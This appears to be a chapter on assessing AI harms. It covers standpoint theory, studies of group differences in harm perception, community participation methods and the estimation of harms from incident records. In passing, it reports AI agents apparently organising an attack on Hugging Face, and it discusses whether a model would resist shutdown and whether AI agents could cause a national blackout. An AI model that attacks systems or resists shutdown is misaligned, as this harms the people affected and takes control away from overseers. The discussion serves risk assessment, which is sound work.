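Marginalised groups may still know something about the steps that could lead to speculative future harms. Claimants who have tried to get a faulty algorithm switched off know how long an institution can keep defending a system despite evidence against it. An assessor should consider their experience when estimating whether a company would shut down a profitable but dangerous model, though it doesn't help in estimating whether the model would resist.

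Technical insiders do have a positional advantage on that question. They work with models that nobody else has used and can read records that nobody else has seen. METR's investigators, for instance, had to go to OpenAI to learn how the agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face. This is situated knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a theory that gives weight to claimants' situated knowledge should also give weight to engineers'.

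An employee gets this access by being hired, not by reflecting critically on power, so it is not yet a standpoint. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* came closer to one because they had acted together and questioned the race their own companies were in, although they are hardly marginalised.

Insiders are most reliable on what current models do. Their advantage shrinks when they forecast what later models will do, because they are then extrapolating like everyone else, and because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are probably more likely to become insiders. Insiders can also overlook evidence they have access to, as OpenAI did when it missed warning signs before the attack. They have no special knowledge of how much risk a society should accept.

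Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an expert evaluator who sees that an AI system's answer threatens somebody's privacy, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets and rate the answer as safe. If the company goes by majority vote, it will treat her judgement as an error. A majority vote would also overrule the one rater who recognises an insult that the others have never heard, so an assessor worried about either kind of harm has a reason to record dissent.

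### Objections to standpoint theory

Critics often complain that standpoint theory treats groups as uniform, as though all women or all benefit claimants saw the world alike. Collins's work was partly a response to this problem, since theories about "women" had often described white women. Defenders reply that people have to work for a standpoint, so some members of a group will lack it and some outsiders will share it. This answers the complaint against the theory, but the complaint still applies to organisations that cite the theory and then recruit by demographic category.

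A harder objection is what the philosopher Louise Antony called the bias paradox. If every view is partial, there seems to be no neutral position from which to judge one better than another. Harding and Wylie can answer that comparing two accounts of a specific question doesn't require a neutral position. Suppose claimants say that the algorithm penalises irregular income, and the agency denies it. An auditor can run the same file through the system with regular and irregular earnings. If the claimants turn out to be right about this and similar questions, they have an advantage on questions of that kind.

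Fazelpour and Fleisher, who accept standpoint theory, point out that a sceptic can reach much the same practical conclusion from weaker premises. Feminist empiricists explain most of these cases by the different evidence that people in different situations have. An assessor can therefore consult claimants without taking a side in the philosophical dispute.

However, the reply to Antony relies on checking results to establish an advantage, and a speculative catastrophe has no results to check. Nobody can yet show in this way that laboratory researchers forecast such an event better than sociologists do, or the other way round.

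The most important objection for the dispute over AI is that pointing to someone's social position does not refute her argument. Margaret Mitchell's remark that ignoring active harms is a privilege may well be true of the people who signed the 2023 letter, but it doesn't answer the argument that a capable system would have reasons to avoid being turned off. Likewise, a wrongful arrest is just as wrong if the person who reports it can't write code. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives examples of this mistake from both camps. Some critics attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, and some defenders of AI safety dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" who work on non-technical problems.

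Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over causes, 26 per cent over forecasts and only 11 per cent over values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure, and knowing who employs each man doesn't settle either question.

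The podcast's guests are mostly experts or close to it, so the pattern may not hold for a dispute between, say, a laboratory director and a benefit claimant, where values could well matter more. Koçak and colleagues also relied on AI systems to find and classify the disagreements. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this tested only the extraction step.

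A person's position matters when the case rests on her word. If an employee reports what an unreleased model did, outsiders can't repeat the observation, so they have to ask what she had access to, what she stands to gain and how accurate she has been before. But they can examine a published argument about machine goals without knowing who wrote it. Similarly, a claimant's statement that a payment stopped is testimony, but an auditor can test her theory about irregular income.

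### Do different groups see different harms?

Standpoint theory predicts that people in different positions will notice different harms, but not how large the differences will be. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured some of these differences for AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their dataset, DIVE, contains the judgements of 637 people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images, with the prompts that produced them, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

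Each figure below is the probability that someone from the first group gives a higher rating than someone from the second. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These effects are small, and the gap between the two generations is close to zero. That gap is statistically significant largely because the study has almost 32,000 responses. The gaps between men and women and between Black and White raters shrink when people judge harm to others, which suggests that raters have some idea of what offends people unlike themselves.

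Small average differences can still change which harms get listed. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a company that asks five people about each image and averages their answers. Among the 450 images that involved bias, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters would probably flag 24 to 28, or about one in eighteen, that panels of other raters would pass. White panels would miss 17 that non-White panels would flag. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the proportion would probably be lower for ordinary images.

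Professional raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse panel flagged. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the professionals, so they could not separate the effect of the raters' training from that of their backgrounds.

DIVE also supports the complaint about treating groups as uniform. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers divided agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04, so knowing only that a rater is a woman barely helps an assessor predict what she will find harmful. Black raters scored 1.12, and Black raters from Generation Z scored almost 1.4, the highest of any group.

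None of this shows that the raters have different priorities. They judged images one at a time, and nobody asked them whether a company should deal with biased images before violent ones, or with either before a speculative catastrophe. Two people can score every image differently and still agree on which problems should come first.

### Levels of worry in opinion surveys

National surveys cover a wider range of harms, but most measure how worried people are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16 per cent expected a positive one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 48 per cent expecting a negative effect, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over. Women were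 more negative than men (Pew Research Center, *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*).

In late June, Pew asked another 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52 per cent were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 31 to 55 per cent over the same period. A difference between age groups in one year may therefore disappear within a few years, which is a reason not to treat it as a fixed feature of social position.

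The gaps between countries and between professions are wider than those between men and women in DIVE, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison. In Pew's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with roughly one in six South Koreans. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public (The Next Web, 2026). The experts may know more about the technology, but they are also more likely to profit from it and less likely to lose a job or a benefit payment because of it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

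Such gaps do not necessarily show that people disagree about which harms come first. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analysed the answers of 5,255 Americans to questions in a 2024 Pew survey about six concerns: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate content, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. It used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, which produced four types of respondent. The largest group, about 43 per cent of people, was typically "very concerned" about all six. Another 18 per cent were typically "somewhat concerned" about all six.

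People who worry about one of these six harms tend to worry about the others too, and much of the variation is in how worried they are overall. Two groups could therefore report very different levels of worry while ranking the harms almost identically. The six did not include human extinction or a loss of control over AI, which leaves open whether people who fear a catastrophe care less about bias. To learn people's priorities, a pollster would have to make them choose, for example by asking them to divide a fixed budget between an audit and preparations for a catastrophe.

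### Two communities that seldom write together

Researchers' choice of topics reveals something about their priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They found that the ethics papers deal more with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers deal more with anticipating the risks of new capabilities. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, research that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. Of all the studies here, this one comes nearest to showing a difference in priorities. But part of the difference follows from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected the papers, since a paper about extinction is less likely to appear at a conference on fairness. They also did not record the authors' gender, ethnicity or income, so their comparison can't show whether priorities differ between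 social groups.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged from the tension between the fields. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the issue, which is too harsh for many of these papers. An AI system scored the texts and gave the lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never mentioned the other field, though researchers measuring error rates in hiring software, for example, may have no reason to bring up extinction.

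In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers. Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of these collaborations stay within one community, either safety or ethics, which is well above the share they found when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random.

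The 83.1 per cent figure may describe only the authors who work purely in safety or purely in ethics. Roytburg and Miller classify 51 per cent of the authors in this network as mixed, because their papers contain keywords from both fields, and the published percentages fit a calculation that leaves these people out. Among collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, which makes about 2.77 internal links for every link to ethics. The equivalent ethics figure, 68.2 per cent, makes about 2.14. Adding the two ratios gives 4.91 internal links for each link between the fields, and 4.91 out of 5.91 is 83.1 per cent.

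Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people link the two communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled in the same network, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. Their result on distance is clearer, with 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

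These figures measure contact between researchers. As Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, two researchers who never write together may still agree on which harms matter most, or read each other's work closely. Specialists in most subjects also write mainly with each other, and the study makes no comparison with other neighbouring fields. Still, safety researchers who rarely work with people who study welfare algorithms are less likely to hear about a harm before somebody publishes it.

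### Why more raters do not supply a standpoint

A company might hire more raters from the groups it has overlooked. Fazelpour and Fleisher use hate speech to explain why this may not work. Suppose nine people label a post and only two of them recognise a coded insult, so the majority vote goes against them. If the company recruits three more people from the same group as those two, and all three recognise the insult, they are still outvoted seven to five.

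The new recruits may not recognise the insult. Belonging to the group makes them more likely to have learned how such insults work, but people learn this by talking and organising with others, and the company has hired them one by one to work alone. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that the company may then know less than it thinks, because it assumes that by recruiting the right categories of people it has heard what they know.

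Rating images for DIVE was far from that kind of reflection. Rastogi and colleagues recruited participants online by gender, age and ethnicity, openly using these as a stand-in for lived experience. Participants took about 37 minutes on average to rate the images. The study is a good test of whether social position affects ratings, but its small effects are not evidence against standpoint theory, because the theory's claim is about people who have reflected together. They don't support the theory either, because showing an epistemic advantage would require an independent way to check which raters were right.

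Asking a language model to respond as a member of a group would is an even poorer substitute. Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate the images as a particular kind of person would, such as an Asian woman of Generation X. The correlation with the real group's ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models may do better, but they would still be predicting the group's ratings, and the assessor would not learn about a harm that nobody in the training data had described.

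Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking raters for their reasons, letting them respond to one another, and working with community leaders and advocacy groups who have already thought about the problem. DIVE partly did this by collecting 5,372 written comments. For the benefits algorithm, a claimants' association that has compared 200 letters can probably tell the regulator more about the scoring rule than 200 claimants who each rate one letter from one to five. The 200 ratings would better indicate how distressed claimants are in general, provided the regulator chose those claimants at random.

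## Involving affected communities in the assessment

Few regulators will find an organised group that has already gathered evidence, such as a claimants' association that has compared 200 letters. Most people affected by an AI system have never met one another, and many don't know the system exists. An assessor who wants their help should first decide how much power they will have over the result. She then has to find them, pay them and explain the system to them. After that, she has to collect the harms they name, let them judge how bad each one is, record their disagreements and tell them what changed.

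### Consultation and decision authority

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, set out the best-known scale of such power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She wrote about federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, where officials often met with residents and then did what they had already planned. The table applies the eight rungs of her ladder to the benefits-fraud algorithm.

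| Rung | In the benefits example |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | The agency puts claimants on an advisory board and uses their names to endorse the algorithm |
| 2. Therapy | Staff teach claimants to cope with stopped payments, as if the claimants were the problem |
| 3. Informing | A leaflet explains the scoring |
| 4. Consultation | Claimants answer a survey, and the agency may ignore the answers |
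| 5. Placation | Two claimants join a board on which ten officials can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Claimants and the agency share decisions, and neither can change the rules alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Claimants have the final say on some decisions, such as when to suspend automatic stops |
| 8. Citizen control | A claimants' organisation runs the system or scraps it |

On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the most important boundary for a risk assessment is between placation and partnership. At placation and below, community members can speak but the agency decides. From partnership upwards, they have decision-making power. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since neither officials nor residents are a single bloc.

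How much power an assessor should give affected communities is disputed. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in Montréal, where participants argued that the communities who will live with a system should hold the decision rights. The resulting proposal includes a community veto. However, the 20 participants were researchers, industry practitioners and advocates, so the workshops don't show that claimants want a veto. Taxpayers and others also have a stake in the fraud algorithm, and elected ministers answer to all of them. A reasonable compromise is to give claimants authority over decisions that affect almost no one else, such as how much warning they get before a payment stops.

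The assessor should say in the invitation whether claimants will make decisions or only comment. If they come expecting to decide and find that they can only comment, they have good reason not to return.

### What companies do now

Official guidance on AI calls for a lot of stakeholder involvement. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups but no companies, and found five hoped-for benefits. Twenty-six organisations wanted to shift decision power towards affected people, and 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system would operate. Twenty-two expected developers to anticipate risks better, 16 hoped for more public understanding and trust, and 15 wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise and monitor systems.

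Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. When asked why they involved other people, 58 per cent said they wanted to understand needs and 48 per cent wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11 per cent wanted to give some control to the people affected. The practitioners often left out groups they knew their system would affect:

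| Group | Said the system affects them | Involved them |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent), which usually happen after managers have fixed the system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press. University projects are not much better, according to a review of 80 research papers that Kallina and colleagues cite. In most of them, outsiders had no influence over the core objectives.

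Kallina and colleagues conclude that involvement in practice mostly serves commercial aims and contributes little to the benefits described in the guidance. The survey supports this, and may even make the industry look better than it is, because the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who favour it. Most respondents were men based in the UK, so practice elsewhere could differ. The evidence is weaker for the study's claim that a group's chance of involvement doesn't depend on whether the system affects it. Four per cent of 130 is about five people, too few for a statistical test to detect much.

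A company with commercial motives can still uncover harms. If it tests a benefits website with claimants, it may well fix a confusing form, because confusion costs it money. It has much less reason to listen to people who neither buy nor use its product.

### Finding and paying participants

The assessor should therefore start from what the system does to people rather than who uses it. Caseworkers use the fraud algorithm, but the people it affects include claimants, their children, landlords who don't receive the rent, and people who qualify for help but never apply because they fear an accusation. She can start with one household whose payment was stopped and ask each person she meets who else was affected. If her list contains only people who bought the system or log in to it, she has made the same mistake as most of the companies in the survey.

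The assessor can recruit people from the list in several ways. A random draw from the agency's files best shows how common a problem is, but it misses people who never applied. Community organisations can reach people who distrust official letters and have already discussed the problem together, but the organisations know less about people who have no contact with them. An open call is cheap but tends to attract confident people with free time. By using two of these routes, the assessor can check whether the two groups report different harms. The regulator should keep participants' names from the agency, because claimants may worry that they will lose their payments if they criticise it.

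One workshop participant told Mushkani and colleagues that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. The assessor should also pay participants for their time. For benefit claimants, this fee could count as irregular income and trigger the rule under investigation, so the regulator needs to agree an exemption with the agency before it pays anyone. If carers and shift workers stop coming after the first meeting, either the funding or the timetable needs to change.

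### Explaining the system

To assess a fraud algorithm, claimants need to know what information goes into it, what happens after a high score, who can overrule it, and which of these things the agency is still willing to change. They don't need to read code. Following one anonymised file from application to stopped payment will probably teach them more than a lecture. The assessor can then ask them to predict what would happen to a different file, to check quickly whether the explanation worked.

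An explanation can also influence which harms people mention. If an assessor introduces the subject with examples of racial bias, she will hear a lot about racial bias and perhaps nothing about appeals that take too long. To guard against this, she can ask people to list harms before the explanation and again afterwards. She should be suspicious if the second list mostly repeats her own examples.

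### A community audit by queer researchers

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, tried out a structured way to collect harms during a 90-minute workshop at a European AI conference. Sixteen queer attendees formed four groups, and each group examined one type of system. They looked for four kinds of harm, using categories that researchers had developed for children's risks online:

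- **Content:** what the system produces, promotes or removes.
- **Conduct:** the behaviour it makes possible or normal.
- **Contact:** the connections it creates or breaks.
- **Contract:** the terms that people have to accept.

Each group had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet covering five stages, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system. The prompts included "Who decided this problem needs solving?" The groups then compared their findings.

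| System | Some of the harms named | Earlier decisions behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot for queer youth | Answers that treat queer identity as an illness; less contact with human therapists | Training on transcripts from a narrow range of therapists |
| Free chatbot with adverts | Adverts for conversion therapy; profiles built from private disclosures | A business model that uses disclosures to sell adverts |
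| Filter for sexually explicit images | Removal of posts by drag performers and transgender people, who can't contest it | An unpublished definition of "explicit" |
| Labelling of hateful content | Distress among queer workers; labels that mark queer culture as harmful | Low-paid subcontracting; a choice of only two labels |

The group with the therapy chatbot also named a benefit. For someone who can't safely see a therapist, the chatbot might be better than no help.

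In all four cases, the participants traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem or collected the data. If they are right, waiting until there is a prototype to consult people is too late. But the worksheet directed every group to the same stages, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the groups agreed. They also didn't compare their method with a technical audit, so they can't show that it finds harms that other audits miss. The participants all had backgrounds in AI and judged descriptions, not real products.

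The audit listed suspected harms, not documented cases. A regulator could run a similar workshop for the benefits algorithm in an afternoon and then send auditors to look for evidence of each harm.

### The ECHO framework

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used a more rigid method to find out which harms people associate with particular flaws in an AI system. They applied it to medical diagnosis and hiring in four steps:

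1. They asked a language model who would have a stake in each system and narrowed its suggestions to four roles. For diagnosis these were a patient, marginalised groups of patients, a developer and a healthcare institution.
2. For each role, they wrote short scenarios about five types of bias. In one type, the training data leave out part of the population. In another, people use the system for something its designers never intended. This made 40 scenarios in total.
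3. They recruited 251 students, who attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two scenarios and picked up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions for every scenario.
4. They put the most popular answers into a grid called an ethical matrix, with a row for each role and a column for each type of bias.

For patients, the most common answer was damage to health and well-being, chosen by 47 to 80 per cent of respondents depending on the type of bias. For job applicants, it was usually lost opportunity. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor stand-in for what it was supposed to measure, 79 per cent thought it would stereotype groups of patients.

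A developer could use such a grid before building anything, because it connects each harm to a decision that is still open. But the evidence in this grid is thin. Each scenario received about 16 answers, and in only one of the eight combinations of system and role was there strong statistical evidence that the type of bias affected which harms people chose. Tantalaki and colleagues produced a second version of the grid that highlights statistically notable links, including one between unrepresentative training data and violence against developers of hiring software. Only about two people (12 per cent) had chosen that harm, and Tantalaki and colleagues say that some participants selected violence for scenarios that contained none.

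The exercise was also participatory only in a loose sense. Most of the students were studying computing or other technical subjects, and they were guessing how a patient or a hospital would be harmed. They had to choose from a list, so they could not report a kind of harm that researchers hadn't already named. The list also left out damage to society as a whole.

### Harms that experts leave out

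Asking the public open questions can reveal harms that experts did not list. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to suggest future uses of AI, then to describe what could go wrong if each use were developed and what people might lose if it were not. Some of the harms they described added to the experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in AI and in the institutions that use it. A regulator checking error rates could easily miss this harm. For example, claimants who no longer believe a benefits agency may ignore a letter that offers them money.

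The study shows that ordinary people can add plausible harms to a list, but it doesn't show how often those harms happen. Its question about what people would lose without the technology is worth borrowing, because an assessor who asks claimants only about harm won't find out that some of them prefer an algorithm to a caseworker who dislikes them.

### Rating severity and recording disagreement

None of these methods ranks the harms. The percentages in ECHO measure how many people expected a harm, and Tantalaki and colleagues leave its severity for experts and stakeholders to discuss later. The assessor can get the number of people affected from case files, but she needs claimants to tell her how badly a harm affects a household and whether it is reversible. For example, a payment refunded after six weeks looks like a corrected mistake in the agency's accounts, even if the family lost its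 home in the fourth week.

When people rate each harm from one to five, they may give nearly everything a five. Asking them to divide 100 points among the harms forces them to choose. They should first do this privately, so that the most confident speaker doesn't sway the others. They should then discuss the harms and divide the points again. The assessor should keep both sets of answers.

The assessor also has to record disagreement, which an average or a majority vote would hide. Tantalaki and colleagues published a grid of the majority's answers along with full tables showing how often people chose each harm. Publishing both is better than publishing either alone, but it doesn't explain why people disagreed.

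For *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI, including a system that decides who qualifies for government support. Each participant judged five of them, gave a reason for each judgement and named a condition that would reverse it. People who rejected a use were more likely than those who accepted it to appeal to a rule, such as that the job needs a human being.

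A claimant's reason for objecting to an automated decision matters to a regulator, because a lower error rate may satisfy someone who fears mistakes but not someone who thinks a person should decide. The assessor should record each position, the reason for it, and what would change it. If the published report gives only a single score for each harm and leaves out dissenting views, it loses information the assessor collected.

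### Reporting what changed

A useful report lists every harm that participants raised, what the agency did about it, who made the decision and why. For example, the agency might report that it now gives 14 days' warning before it stops a payment, that it refused to remove the income check because the law requires one, and that it will decide about appeals by March. Participants should see a draft and be able to correct it. Many organisations report how many workshops they held, but participants can't tell from that number whether it was worth coming.

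Organisations often fail to act on what affected communities tell them. Nearly half of the people Kallina et al. interviewed said the main challenge was getting colleagues to act on stakeholders' input. The regulator can reduce this problem by making a named official responsible for each response and meeting the participants again after six months. If no participant can identify anything that changed, and nobody has explained why, then the process, whatever the regulator called it, was on one of the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

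### Replacing people with simulated participants

All this takes months, while a language model can play a claimant in seconds. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes one of the more sophisticated versions of this idea, tested on companion chatbots. The program starts with a few roles, such as developer and regulator, and asks a language model playing each role who else has a stake. It repeats this until no new roles appear. The simulated stakeholders then suggest risks and pass them on through a network in which most links are between closely related roles and a few connect distant ones. The program ranks the risks, giving priority to those from roles that connect otherwise separate groups. A simulated parent, for instance, warned that a child might rely on the chatbot and fail to develop friendships.

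In one test, Zhou and colleagues compared the program with simpler uses of language models. They report that the risks it produced scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those from a single model. But this result is hard to interpret because of how they scored the risks. They had 244 risks from workshops with 45 AI practitioners, and they scored the program only on the 108 that it had also produced. Any risk that the program produced and the practitioners did not would therefore have been left out of the novelty score. The program also failed to match the other 136 risks, more than half of the practitioners' total.

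The other test is more relevant to an assessor because it used the program to help people rather than replace them. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Six teams started with risks supplied by the program and five with risks supplied by the practitioners. The teams then worked out what each risk might lead to, and what might follow from that.

| Average number per team | Started from simulated risks | Started from practitioners' risks |
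|---|---|---|
| All risks | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-step consequences | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third-step consequences | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Privacy and security risks | 1.0 | 1.5 |

This result is promising, though with so few teams, a couple of talkative ones could account for much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues counted and classified the risks the teams listed but didn't test their quality. No team started without a list, so the study can't show whether a list from the program is better than none.

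Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't show whether any real parent shares the simulated parent's fear, how much it matters to her, or whether she would accept the risk in return for some benefit. A simulated claimant can't agree to a compromise on behalf of real ones. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the tool to avoid real participation, and say that nobody should submit its output to auditors or regulators as evidence from stakeholders. An assessor can reasonably use it before consulting people to find roles she has overlooked, such as a debt adviser, but she should then find real people in those roles.

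### Unpaid work and public relations

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that much participation in machine learning is unpaid and uncredited work. For example, people who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human may also be labelling training data. Sloane et al. also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation appears to involve people in order to make a system look legitimate.

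Paying participants answers part of the complaint about their work. It doesn't stop the agency from using their involvement for public relations, and may make this easier if the agency can say that claimants were on the project team. Participants need the right to publish their own account and to withdraw their names. The organiser should also state in advance what findings would lead it to stop or change the system. If nothing claimants said could have had that effect, the exercise was research at best, and the agency shouldn't present it as shared decision-making.

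Some communities may prefer not to take part in the assessment, which is sensible if they think the system shouldn't exist and the agency has already decided to keep it. But the assessor then hears mainly from the agency and its suppliers. A claimants' association can refuse a seat on the agency's board and still reduce this imbalance by sending its evidence straight to the regulator.

### Who reaches the room

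The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò raises a different problem in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). People who reach the rooms where others make decisions have usually had advantages, such as education or legal status, that most of their group lack. If everyone else in the room defers to them as speaking for the whole group, the people outside may be no better off. The audit by Pranav and colleagues has this problem, as they partly acknowledge. All 16 participants could attend an AI conference in Europe. One group discussed queer data workers in countries that criminalise them, and those workers would have found it far harder to get there.

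An agency could abuse this argument by dismissing every critic as unrepresentative. Whether that objection is fair depends on what the critic says. One claimant with a bank statement can show that the algorithm stopped her payment by mistake, however unusual she is. If she says that most claimants have the same problem, or that all of them would rank it as their top concern, the regulator needs to hear from a wider sample.

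Táíwò wants people to build knowledge and institutions with marginalised people instead of simply deferring to them, and gives the example of Flint, Michigan. Residents there knew that something was wrong with their water, but officials dismissed their complaints until the residents worked with scientists to test it. Claimants and auditors could investigate the fraud algorithm together in the same way.

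### Speaking for people who cannot attend

Participation inherently favours present harms, because people who have suffered one can describe it at a meeting. Nobody can describe a speculative harm from experience, and some of its possible victims are not yet born. An assessor who relies heavily on participants could rank a catastrophe low just because no victim was there to describe it.

However, many of the people a speculative harm would affect are already alive. If AI agents blacked out the country, nearly everyone would suffer, and people who depend on ventilators at home would be in immediate danger. They have not experienced a blackout caused by AI, but some people have lived through other long blackouts. After Hurricane Maria cut off Puerto Rico's electricity in 2017, some residents waited almost a year to get it back. They know what happens to refrigerated medicine, wages and elderly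 neighbours in a long blackout. They can help an assessor judge how severe one would be, though not how likely AI agents are to cause it.

When a harm could affect a whole country, a government can set up a citizens' assembly. It selects members by lot so that they roughly match the population, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. France did this in 2019 with a climate convention of 150 people. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them, so the members had less authority than they expected.

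A citizens' assembly is well placed to say how much money or convenience people would give up to reduce a risk. But it would struggle to estimate the risk of losing control over AI, because its members would have to rely on experts who disagree. The choice of witnesses could then decide the outcome. Letting AI ethics and AI safety researchers each choose some of the witnesses would help, because inviting only one community would undermine the exercise.

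People not yet born can't be in the lottery, but members can speak on their behalf. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested this with a laboratory game in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups could take more money for themselves and leave less for later groups. When one member was assigned to represent the later groups, 60 per cent of groups chose the option that left more, compared with 28 per cent otherwise. So giving someone this role can change a decision, at least when the sums are small, but it doesn't mean that the representative knows what future people would want.

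An appointed representative can speak for future generations for longer. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews what public bodies do and makes recommendations to them but can't block their decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after a single term. The main weakness of such posts is that politicians can abolish them if the representative annoys them, while future generations can neither defend her nor replace her if she gets their interests wrong.

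Experts can act as proxies in a narrower sense, by estimating how a decision made now would change later generations' options. Nobody else is likely to know whether people could recover from a particular failure of control. But experts have no special authority on how much people alive today should sacrifice, and many work for AI companies. The assessor should ask for their reasoning in writing and record their disagreements, as she would with claimants.

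A regulator could combine all three. Experts would describe what might happen, an assembly would weigh the sacrifices needed to prevent it, and an appointed representative would keep pressing for answers after the assembly disbanded. All three can speak most reliably for interests that future people almost certainly have, such as staying alive and being able to reverse their ancestors' mistakes. They can only guess whether our descendants would mind having AI run their governments. How much future people's interests should count against those of people alive today is a separate question about ranking.

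## Estimating likelihood and severity from uneven evidence

After listing the harms and hearing from the people affected, an assessor has to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. For the benefits-fraud algorithm, she has case files, appeal decisions and error rates. For a national blackout caused by AI agents, she has expert opinion, a theory of how it might happen and perhaps a forecast. She needs to know how each kind of evidence can mislead her before she compares the two harms.

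### Incident records and error rates

Public registers such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI. They are good evidence that a harm happens but poor evidence of how often, because many cases are never reported to them, especially when the victims have little power. Suppose an algorithm wrongly stops 10,000 benefit payments. If half of the claimants realise that the decision was wrong, a fifth of them appeal, and journalists cover one appeal in 50, the register will contain 20 cases. It might also contain 20 break-ins at companies, out of a true total of 25, because companies have security staff and often a legal duty to report.

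*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Dutch welfare case, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The tax authority began using a risk-scoring model in 2013, but the government didn't resign over the scandal until January 2021. In 2015, an assessor searching for incidents would probably have found nothing.

The regulator can estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose a claimants' association knows of 200 wrongly stopped payments, a tribunal has upheld 300 appeals, and 60 people appear on both lists. The tribunal has recorded 30 per cent of the association's cases. If it has also recorded 30 per cent of all cases, the total is 1,000. This estimate is probably too low, because people who join an association are also more likely to appeal. A random audit of stopped payments would be better, since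 it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

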